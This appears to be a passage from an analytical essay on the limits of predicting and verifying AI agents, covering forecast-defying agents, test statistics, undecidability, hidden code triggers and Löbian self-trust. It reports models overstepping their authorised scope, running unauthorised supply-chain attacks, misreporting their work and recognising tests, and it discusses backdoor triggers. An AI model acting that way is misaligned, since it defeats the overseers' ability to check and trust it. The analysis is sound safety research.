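Even if the reader has the right inputs and the right version, and the copy displays its plan, the reader may not understand it. Arbital uses the term *strong cognitive uncontainability* for cases where people don't know all the rules of a domain and might not recognise the AI's solution even if someone told them about it in advance. MIRI's air conditioner example shows this for physics. Arbital also counts human psychology as a rich domain, and says such domains are more likely to have rules we don't know. For example, the copy's plan might be to send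 one friendly letter to a government official. The reader could understand every word without seeing what the official will do after reading it.

### Forecasts that an agent can defeat

Even a reader with enough hardware and all the relevant facts can fail if the agent learns of the forecast. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone gives it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. She calls this a *counterpredictive device*, and a few lines of ordinary code are enough to make one. With 1 for green and 0 for red, a box that receives the prediction p flashes

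D(p) = 1 − p.

A correct prediction would have to satisfy p = 1 − p. The only solution is one half, which isn't a colour.

A predictor who has the box's complete code can try to simulate it. But the simulation needs as input the very prediction it was supposed to produce, and more time or computing power doesn't help. Ismael uses this point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who argued that people can't in general foresee their own decisions without doing something at least as complex as simulating them. She replies that the amount of computation doesn't matter, because anyone who learned the result of the simulation could do the opposite.

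An onlooker who sees which prediction goes into the box can easily predict which light will flash. So can a predictor who keeps the prediction secret, because the box's input then doesn't depend on it. But secrecy works only if the agent can't work out the prediction for itself. Ismael mentions a version of the puzzle by the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which the device has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and acts against the result.

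In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) describe a program whose output a given predictor can't always forecast. Let A(S, i) be the predictor's forecast of whether program S will output 0 or 1 on input i. Their program, R, takes the code of any program p, computes A(p, p) and outputs the opposite. When R is given its own code, A(R, R) is the forecast of R's output, and R outputs the opposite. The predictor therefore gets this case wrong or never finishes. A predictor that simulates R step by step never finishes, because it has to simulate R running the predictor, which is simulating R, and so on.

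But a real agent can defeat a secret forecast this way only if it can calculate the forecast before it has to act. A predictor with far more computing power than the agent can stay ahead of it. A weaker reader probably can't, because the agent can probably repeat any method the reader has the computing power to use. To keep the forecast secret, the reader may have to base it partly on facts the agent doesn't have.

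An AI can also learn a forecast from how people act on it. If people leave an AI running only when they predict that it will keep its promise, an AI that is still running can infer that they expect it to keep the promise. An AI that behaved like Ismael's box would then break it.

Fortunately, the people don't need a forecast that stays true whatever they announce. They can run the copy as if they had already predicted that it would keep its promise and accepted the deal, and then see what it does. They can also run it as if they had predicted the opposite. With two forecasts and two possible actions, an agent can react in four ways:

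| Agent | If told "you will keep it" | If told "you will break it" | Announced forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | keeps | keeps | "keep" |
| Always breaks | breaks | breaks | "break" |
| Conforms | keeps | breaks | both |
| Defies | breaks | keeps | neither |

Two runs are enough to find out which kind of agent it is. Any announced forecast about the defiant agent will be wrong, but the reader still knows what the agent will do after each announcement, and so knows to turn down the deal. The missing inputs are therefore a bigger obstacle for these people than self-reference, because each run must also include everything else the AI will have seen by the time it decides.

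### What a clean record is worth

A reader who doesn't know the agent's future inputs can run the copy on many plausible ones and count how often it fails. Unlike a person, the copy can be restored to the same state before each run, so the reader can change one fact at a time, such as whether the off switch works.

Suppose the copy would fail on a fraction p of the inputs that the reader chooses from. The probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

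(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the reader can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher than that, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good for large n, but with only ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

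A thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%. At that limit, an agent that makes a million similar choices a day could still fail nearly 3,000 times daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the reader would need about three million such trials, each of which takes as much computation as the agent's own decision.

The trials also have to be independent. If the agent is deterministic, running it a thousand times on the same input with the same seed amounts to one trial. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one question may not provide much more evidence than a single trial.

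Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs like those the reader tested. If a program misbehaves only when its input is one particular twelve-digit number, a million trials with random twelve-digit numbers have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault. Someone reading the code could spot it in seconds if the program is tidy.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of inputs can matter. OpenAI built one of them after a large group of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Even if the test had included only 100 independent attempts, the rule of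 three would put GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on tasks of this kind below about 3%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking in its own simulated cybersecurity scenarios. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, Astra carried on even though the instructions said that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

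The two results aren't strictly comparable. AISI tested the model before its public release and without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected some of its behaviour. Still, anyone who had used the 3/n rule on OpenAI's result to bound the failure rate in AISI's scenarios would have been badly wrong. OpenAI added a similar warning to the model's system card on 9 September, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

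Some models can recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean test record gives no upper bound on how often it will fail elsewhere. The people in the bargain could tell the copy that nobody can switch it off any more, but the copy would have to believe them.

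### How OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

One genuine failure in a test shows that an agent can fail, but successes can't rule out failure unless they cover every possible input. Tests are therefore better at giving people reasons to reject an agent than to trust it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

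OpenAI had the weights, the hardware to run them and the records of how it had trained the model, which is more than almost any reader could hope for. It still learned of these faults by running the model and watching what it did. A study of the weights might also have found them, but having the complete code didn't make testing unnecessary.

The case also shows why test results for one version may not hold for the next. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on OpenAI's test of staying within scope, but its successor fell short in this respect. Mint reports that the newer model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that gives up less easily may also be less ready to stop at the limit of what it is permitted to do.

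On 17 November OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card passages thezvi quotes, the new model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's tests had again found a fault in how a model described what it had done, but this time the company released the model and published the finding.

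## Questions about programs that no general method can answer

Observers can't be sure that an agent will go on keeping a promise, however long they watch a copy of it do so. To learn that the agent will never do something, they have to work it out from the code, and no single method can answer such questions for every program.

### The halting problem

The simplest such question is whether a program will ever stop. For example, nobody has proved that the toy program, which started from 27, would reach 1 from every other starting number. The *halting problem* is to find a method that takes any program and any input and always determines, in finite time, whether the program stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Such problems are called *undecidable*.

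The proof works like Nayakar and Srikanth's argument about a program that outputs the opposite of its own forecast. Suppose a checker H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program Z that takes any program's code, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite of H's answer. H would be wrong about what Z does when Z is given its own code, so no such checker can exist.

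A reader can always run a program to see whether it stops. If it does, the reader has the answer, but a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or never.

Undecidability is therefore different from irreducibility, which means only that there is no fast way to get a result. Anyone can find the state of Rule 30's centre cell after n steps by running the automaton, even if no quicker method exists. But every method for solving the halting problem fails on some programs, however much time and computing power it uses.

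### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from stopping to almost everything a program might do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no general method can tell from the code which ones have it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no method can decide, for every program, whether it just adds one to any number it receives.

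The proof is a *reduction*, which means that a solution to the new problem would also solve one already known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always recognise programs that add one. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, write a new program t that does the following with any number n:

1. Run p on x and ignore the result.
2. Output n + 1.

If p stops on x, t reaches its second step and adds one to every number. If p runs forever, t never outputs anything. So t adds one exactly when p stops on x, and a checker that could always tell whether such a program adds one would solve the halting problem. The checker needs only t's code, so nobody has to run t.

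The same argument works for other properties if we replace the second step with any program that has the property, provided that a program that runs forever lacks it. If a program that runs forever has the property, we use the opposite property instead.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can count the lines in a program or check whether it contains a certain instruction. But whether an agent will keep a promise is a question about its behaviour, so the theorem applies.

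### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. They ask for a procedure that takes any program R and any input D and decides whether running R on D will harm humans. To prove that there isn't one, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two steps:

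1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The paper assumes that the first step, running T on I, can't hurt anyone because T is isolated. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program does harm would solve the halting problem. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's writers, says that in practice people waiting for a verdict wouldn't know whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

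The theorem is correct, but the paper's title suggests more than the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A checker that blocked every program would never let a harmful one through, but it would fail this definition because it would also block harmless ones. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and never makes a mistake in either direction. They conclude that people must accept some rate of error, however small, but all of those errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

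### One program instead of all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas people usually want to know about a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Rice acknowledged this in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

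The history of *busy beavers* is a good example. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes the most symbols before stopping of any halting machine with the same number of states. No general method can identify busy beavers. Alfonseca and colleagues cite about 40 five-state machines that people believed, but couldn't prove, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases by proving that any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps from a blank tape will never stop. Anyone can now decide whether such a machine stops by running it for that long. A limit like this exists for every number of states, but no program can calculate it for all of them, since that would solve the halting problem for machines started on a blank tape. AI systems are also far more complicated than five-state machines.

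HaltHarm is one short program, yet no method can decide, for every input, whether it will do harm. So it isn't quite enough to reply that people have only one program to judge. But a reader can reject HaltHarm without such a method, because it will obviously do harm on some inputs, such as programs that stop at once.

Other short programs are harder to judge. A program of a few lines that takes no input could check each even number above 2 in turn and do harm if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To show that this program is harmless, a reader would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

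Concentrating on one program doesn't guarantee that the analysis will succeed. For any given set of sound proof rules, some programs will never do harm even though the rules can't prove it. Otherwise, a reader could settle any case of the halting problem by running the program while searching for a proof that it never stops, because either the program would stop or the search would find a proof.

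CSER expects such programs to be rare in practice, because writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can run any other program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable one wouldn't need to. This design is plausible, but it excludes agents that write and run their own code, which is a useful ability. CSER also accepts that a program predictable in principle can still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

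### Programs with a time limit

If a program must stop within a million steps, a reader can find out what it does on a known input by running it for that long. The limit also restricts how much input the program can read, so there are only finitely many inputs to try. The reader could therefore, in principle, answer any question about its outputs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems this way. A standard neural network already does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input is L bits long, a reader can check all 2ᴸ possible inputs against a stated requirement. The paper calls this decidable but intractable, and even short inputs show why. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has

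2⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴⁰

possible values. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Some networks treat large groups of inputs in the same simple way, so a reader could check group by group, but there may be far too many groups as well.

Knowing that a program always stops doesn't make its other properties decidable if its inputs can be of any size, contrary to what Melo and colleagues say. For example, a program might receive a number n, run another program p for n steps, and do harm only if p has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it does harm for some n exactly when p eventually stops, so no general method can tell whether programs like this are harmless. Rice had already proved that his theorem holds even for functions that give an answer for every input.

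Agents also tend to have no time limit. A language model stops after a set number of words, but agent software keeps calling it in a loop, so the whole system may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state it can't leave.

The halting problem still matters in practice, even though every real computer has limited memory. A computer with a million bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must be repeating itself. But that number has 301,030 digits, and no real computer could run for that many steps. The paper suggests designing for something more like 2⁸⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would finish in about two weeks.

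Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite machines can only be checked case by case. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. Checking an AI on today's hardware therefore doesn't settle how it will behave on the hardware it moves to next. This is a problem for the people in the bargain, because the AI wants to grow. They could insist on a limit to its size and lifetime, but the promise is about the distant future, and a limit generous enough for the AI to keep that promise would leave them far too much to check.

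### Accepting only programs built to be analysed

A reader can accept only programs written in a form designed for analysis. Suppose a programming language requires the programmer to state in advance how many times each loop will repeat, and has no other way of repeating a step. Every program in the language stops, so the reader only has to check that the programmer followed the rules. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this check, because it is a question about the program's text.

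Melo and colleagues describe a more general version, which starts with a few components that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This gives an unlimited number of programs with the property. One of their designs adds a filter to a model that always finishes. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless standard reply, so nobody needs to predict what the model will output. The filter would slow down a model that never produced such outputs, but would not otherwise change its behavior.

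The filter's weakness is its judge. A judge that detects an order to move money out of a certain account is easy to write, but one that detects harm would have to predict an output's effects in the world. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

A filter also casts doubt on Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But a program could keep rewriting everything except a filter that it cannot alter or bypass. Even if its behaviour never stopped changing, a reader could still prove that the filter would block every forbidden output.

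If the reader accepts only programs in a certain class, can always tell whether a program belongs to it, and every program in the class is safe, then the reader will also turn away some safe programs. Otherwise, checking membership would decide safety for all programs, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Accepting only programs that have been proven correct may mean giving up a lot. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER's reply cites a more ambitious success, the verification of an operating system. But today's leading AI systems are trained networks, not assembled from proven parts, so applying this policy strictly would mean rejecting them all, including any that would have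 behaved as promised.

### Code written to hide something

A reader may also be unable to answer a question about a program that has a time limit and only finitely many inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an author can write a program so that no efficient reader can learn certain facts about it, even with the complete code. For example, the program may behave differently on one secret input, called a trigger. No efficient reader can find the trigger or distinguish the program from a similar one without a trigger much more reliably than by guessing.

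"Efficient" here means that the reader's computing time grows only moderately as the secret gets longer. These facts are decidable, because a reader with unlimited time could try every input. But a 256-bit secret has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If there is no better method than trying them, each additional bit doubles the reader's work and adds almost nothing to the author's, so even a reader with far more computing power than the author is at a disadvantage.

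The main assumption is that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Login software relies on it to recognise a password without storing it. Nobody has proved the assumption, but decades of failed attempts to break the best-known systems are good reason to rely on it. Stronger assumptions allow an author to hide more, but cryptographers have proved that no method works on every program if it must hide everything except what people could learn by running the program.

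CSER's observation that it takes deliberate effort to write an unpredictable program is much less reassuring when the program's author has a reason to make that effort. If people trained the agent and kept control of its weights, such a trigger would be unlikely to appear by accident. But if the AI in the bargain wrote or rewrote the code it hands over, it may have had both the motive and the skill to hide one. Even if that code is complete and accurate, as the disclosure case assumes, it might not reveal the circumstances in which the AI would break its promise.

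## Reasoning about a smarter agent without knowing its actions

Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust an agent without knowing its exact future actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who decided to run the program against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded that it would try to win and would be good at it.

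An agent may have to reason this way about itself. A chess program that could think for another minute can't yet predict which move it will choose, because if it could, it wouldn't need the extra minute. But it should use the minute only if it expects the extra thinking to aim at winning. Arbital calls an agent *reflectively stable* if it wants to think the way it already thinks.

Most research on the subject has been about AI systems that improve themselves. Soares and Fallenstein think people are likely to build a system that creates a superintelligence, rather than build the superintelligence directly. The result would then depend on how well the first system, the parent, judged its successor. Like a reader with an agent's code, the parent has the complete design of something more capable than itself. Under Vinge's Principle, it cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation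 before deciding whether to build it, unless the parent has more time or hardware than the successor.

### A rule for approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a paper in June 2013 in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized this problem. They studied *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of very similar agents that approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

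In the basic set-up, the parent has a goal and a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. An action is "safe" if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. The parent takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe. One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". By studying the successor's design, the parent can prove that

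for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b is safe).

For example, the parent might check that the successor's motors start only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The successor's actions appear here only in the quantifier "for every action b", so the parent doesn't have to name any action the successor will take or find any of the successor's proofs.

Before it can build the successor, the parent must also prove that

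for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

The two statements differ only by the box. To remove the box, the parent needs to know that whatever T proves about safety is true. A person who trusts T will accept this at once, but the parent has to prove it in T.

### Löb's theorem

The mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is usually impossible. His theorem concerns any theory like T and any sentence φ:

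If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I have a proof of φ, then φ is true" only for sentences that it proves anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one can write L so that T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

So L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The argument also uses three facts about T. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it does. T can prove that anything following from two provable sentences is provable too. And T can prove that every provable sentence is provably provable. The argument then goes like this:

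1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can prove that it proves step 1, so it proves □L → □(□L → φ).
3. It follows that T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. T also proves □L → □□L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves □L → □φ.
6. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. With step 5, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
7. That is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
8. T therefore proves □L.
9. From steps 6 and 8, T proves φ.

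If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T has no proof of 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The parent doesn't know which proofs the successor will find, so for a disastrous action d, it needs to show that if T proves "d is safe", then d is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can show this only if it proves that d is safe, which it can't do if it proves only true statements. Even if the parent has a proof that d is *not* safe, it still has to rule out that T also proves the opposite, which means proving that T is consistent.

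Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent refuses to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does, although nothing is wrong with the successor. The parent would have the same trouble approving its own future actions. It could look for the successor's proofs and check them itself, but then it would be doing the work it wanted to delegate.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

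One remedy is to give the parent a stronger theory. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent using T+1 can approve a successor using T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. Repeating the step that produced T+1 a hundred times gives T+100, which allows a hundred generations of successors. Some theories sit above all of these finite levels, but a parent using the lowest of them has to choose some finite level for its successor, which limits the number of generations that can follow.

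Each generation also loses mathematical power. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights. Adding the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true allows a proof for all heights. So a parent that hands down a weaker theory builds a successor that can prove less than the parent can, though the goal was presumably to build a more capable one.

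A looser rule, which counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, would allow disastrous actions. The hope is that any chain of such proofs will eventually lead back to a proof of safety. But this definition makes it easy to prove in T that if T proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable.

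Another approach uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which assumes that whatever the next one proves is true. Trust can then be passed on indefinitely without any theory directly assuming that its own proofs are correct. The simplest form of this approach fails. T₀ can show that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₁ proves everything T₀ proves. Since T₀ assumes that whatever T₁ proves is true, it can prove that its own proofs are correct, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

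Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper avoids this by making each assumption conditional. Tₙ may rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, which is stronger than T. T₀ can check this condition for any particular n but can't prove it for every n, so it can no longer raise all the numbers at once. This works if set theory is consistent, and it gives each generation a theory as strong as its parent's. But T₀ can still show that it would contradict itself if the condition held for every n, so it proves that the condition fails for some n. An agent using T₀ would therefore have to believe that set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

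The paper's other method, *parametric polymorphism*, adds an unknown number k to the theory. If k is greater than zero, the agent may treat a proof of φ as showing that φ is true with k − 1 in place of k. When the successor proves an action safe for k steps, the parent can conclude it is safe for k − 1. Mathematicians outside the system can show that k can be arbitrarily large, so they know the guarantee can cover any number of steps. The agent knows nothing about k and has to qualify its conclusions with "if k is positive". It isn't clear what k would represent to a real agent. Both methods show that an agent can approve successors as strong as itself, but neither plausibly describes how a sensible agent would think.

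### Trust without proof

An agent that weighs probabilities can act without a proof by choosing the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. But according to MIRI's summary of a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, this framework fails to reflect Vinge's Principle. Its standard form assumes logical omniscience, so a parent that had its successor's code would already know all of the successor's actions.

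Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to do better in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

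The standard illustration is a game with a perfect predictor, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and looks only at what happens next will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45,

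so an updateless agent pays. It has no need to bind itself in advance, because it still acts on the commitment when the time comes.

If an updateless agent picks its entire policy at the start, one can easily prove that it has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decision that it would have to trust. They also think a powerful agent could not realistically settle everything in one enormous calculation. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time. In situation o it takes the action a with the highest value of

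E(u | I do a in situation o),

where u is the agent's utility and E is its expectation according to its original beliefs.

An agent like this can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red in the other round, its expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green. It may therefore press red twice, even though it would earn more by rewriting itself to always press green. A theorem about self-trust has to assume that such situations don't arise.

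### The theorem of 2025

Suppose the agent has one decision to make on Monday and another on Tuesday. On Monday it could rewrite itself so that it is certain to take some particular action on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers this to its best option that involves no rewriting. They make five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A rewrite fixes one action in one other situation and can't cause further rewrites.
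- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Forcing an action is worth exactly as much as taking the same action without being forced. The world doesn't reward or punish the agent for how it reaches its decisions.
- *Action Coordination.* The action that looks best for Tuesday alone also belongs to the best combination of actions for the two days.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, but it need not know what that will be.
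- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving Tuesday's action to a calculation of the best combination as it would with the best combination it could name.

Let b be an action that the agent could force itself to take on Tuesday. The proof has five steps:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing b is worth as much as acting the same way on Monday without the rewrite and then taking b anyway.
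2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action without rewriting and a Tuesday action.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least this much if it takes the best such action on Monday and then does whatever the calculation of the best combination gives for Tuesday.
4. By Action Coordination, that calculation gives the same Tuesday action as UDT 1.0.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it expects this much from its best Monday action with Tuesday left open.

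Forcing b is therefore never worth more than leaving the decision until Tuesday. As with the tiling agents, the argument relies only on the rule for choosing the later action.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. In an earlier chess example, move A gave a 60% chance of winning, and move B gave 95% if a combination worked, which had a one in ten chance. A player who would find out before moving could expect to win 63.5% of the time. Now suppose the combination does work but the player hasn't analysed it yet. The player will rate the best move at 95% after the analysis, so the assumption requires them to expect at least 95% already. A sensible player breaks the assumption whenever further thought will turn up something unexpectedly good.

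Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent has to estimate the value of its later action as accurately as if it knew what that action would be.

The other assumptions matter too. Fairness fails if people read the agent's code and penalise it for how it reasons, regardless of what it does. Limited Self-Modification excludes an AI that rewrites most of itself, which is the case people worry about. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this restriction considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference, so an agent that is indifferent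 between keeping a safeguard and removing it might still remove it.

### Learning how far to trust oneself

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make mistakes about its later choice. Suppose the agent underestimates the value of leaving Tuesday's action to the calculation by at most ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify this error, so

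E(force b) ≤ E(best action without rewriting) + ε.

A small error therefore gives the agent at most a small reason to rewrite itself. The follow-up then considers an agent that faces the same decisions over and over and learns from the results. If εₜ is what the agent loses in round t by not choosing the best combination, the follow-up argues that the average loss,

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / T,

approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

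This is a more believable requirement than getting the value right in advance, but the average loss can approach zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes. Suppose it makes one in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). There are 1,000 such rounds in the first million, so the average loss is a thousandth of the loss from a single mistake, and it keeps falling. This may be good enough for an agent that makes millions of small decisions, but it offers little reassurance about a promise that comes due only once.

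The follow-up also has to assume that learning what the agent does in one situation doesn't change the probabilities of what it does in the other. That is hard to accept when the same code makes both choices. One alternative is to require that the agent's action in one situation be best whatever it does in the other, but this no longer guarantees the best policy overall. Another is to require the agent to explore, so that it learns from experience how good its options are. Exploring works badly for a promise that matters only once, because an agent that breaks it to see what happens can't go back and keep it.

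The agent in the follow-up forms its beliefs by *logical induction*, a method from Garrabrant and colleagues in which each sentence has a price that serves as its probability. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has done more computing can take money from a reasonable person, so logical induction considers only traders with limited computing power.

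Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Roughly, conditional on next year's price for a sentence being above 90%, the probability it gives that sentence now is at least about 90%. This plays a similar role to the inference from "my successor has proved it" to "it is true", which Löb's theorem blocks, but it is approximate and holds only in the long run.

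Logical induction is hard to combine with updateless decision theory, which relies on the agent's original beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use its later, better beliefs unless it has a good reason to stick to the earlier ones.

They illustrate this with a version of the coin game in which nobody knows the coin's bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay. Demski and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to make an agent treat the results of its own thinking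 this way.

### Whether this matters for agents that don't prove things

Löb's theorem may have little to do with today's leading AI systems, since they don't search for a proof before they act. MIRI accepts in its summary that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considers proof the best model of abstract reasoning then available. Stuart Armstrong went further in 2013, observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

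Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the obstacles carry over to early systems of logic that use probabilities. They also note that people often turn to formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a careful AI might do the same before changing itself. The case for proof is stronger when an agent makes many changes. Suppose it will modify itself a billion times and wants a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong. If p is the risk of each change and the risks are independent, it needs

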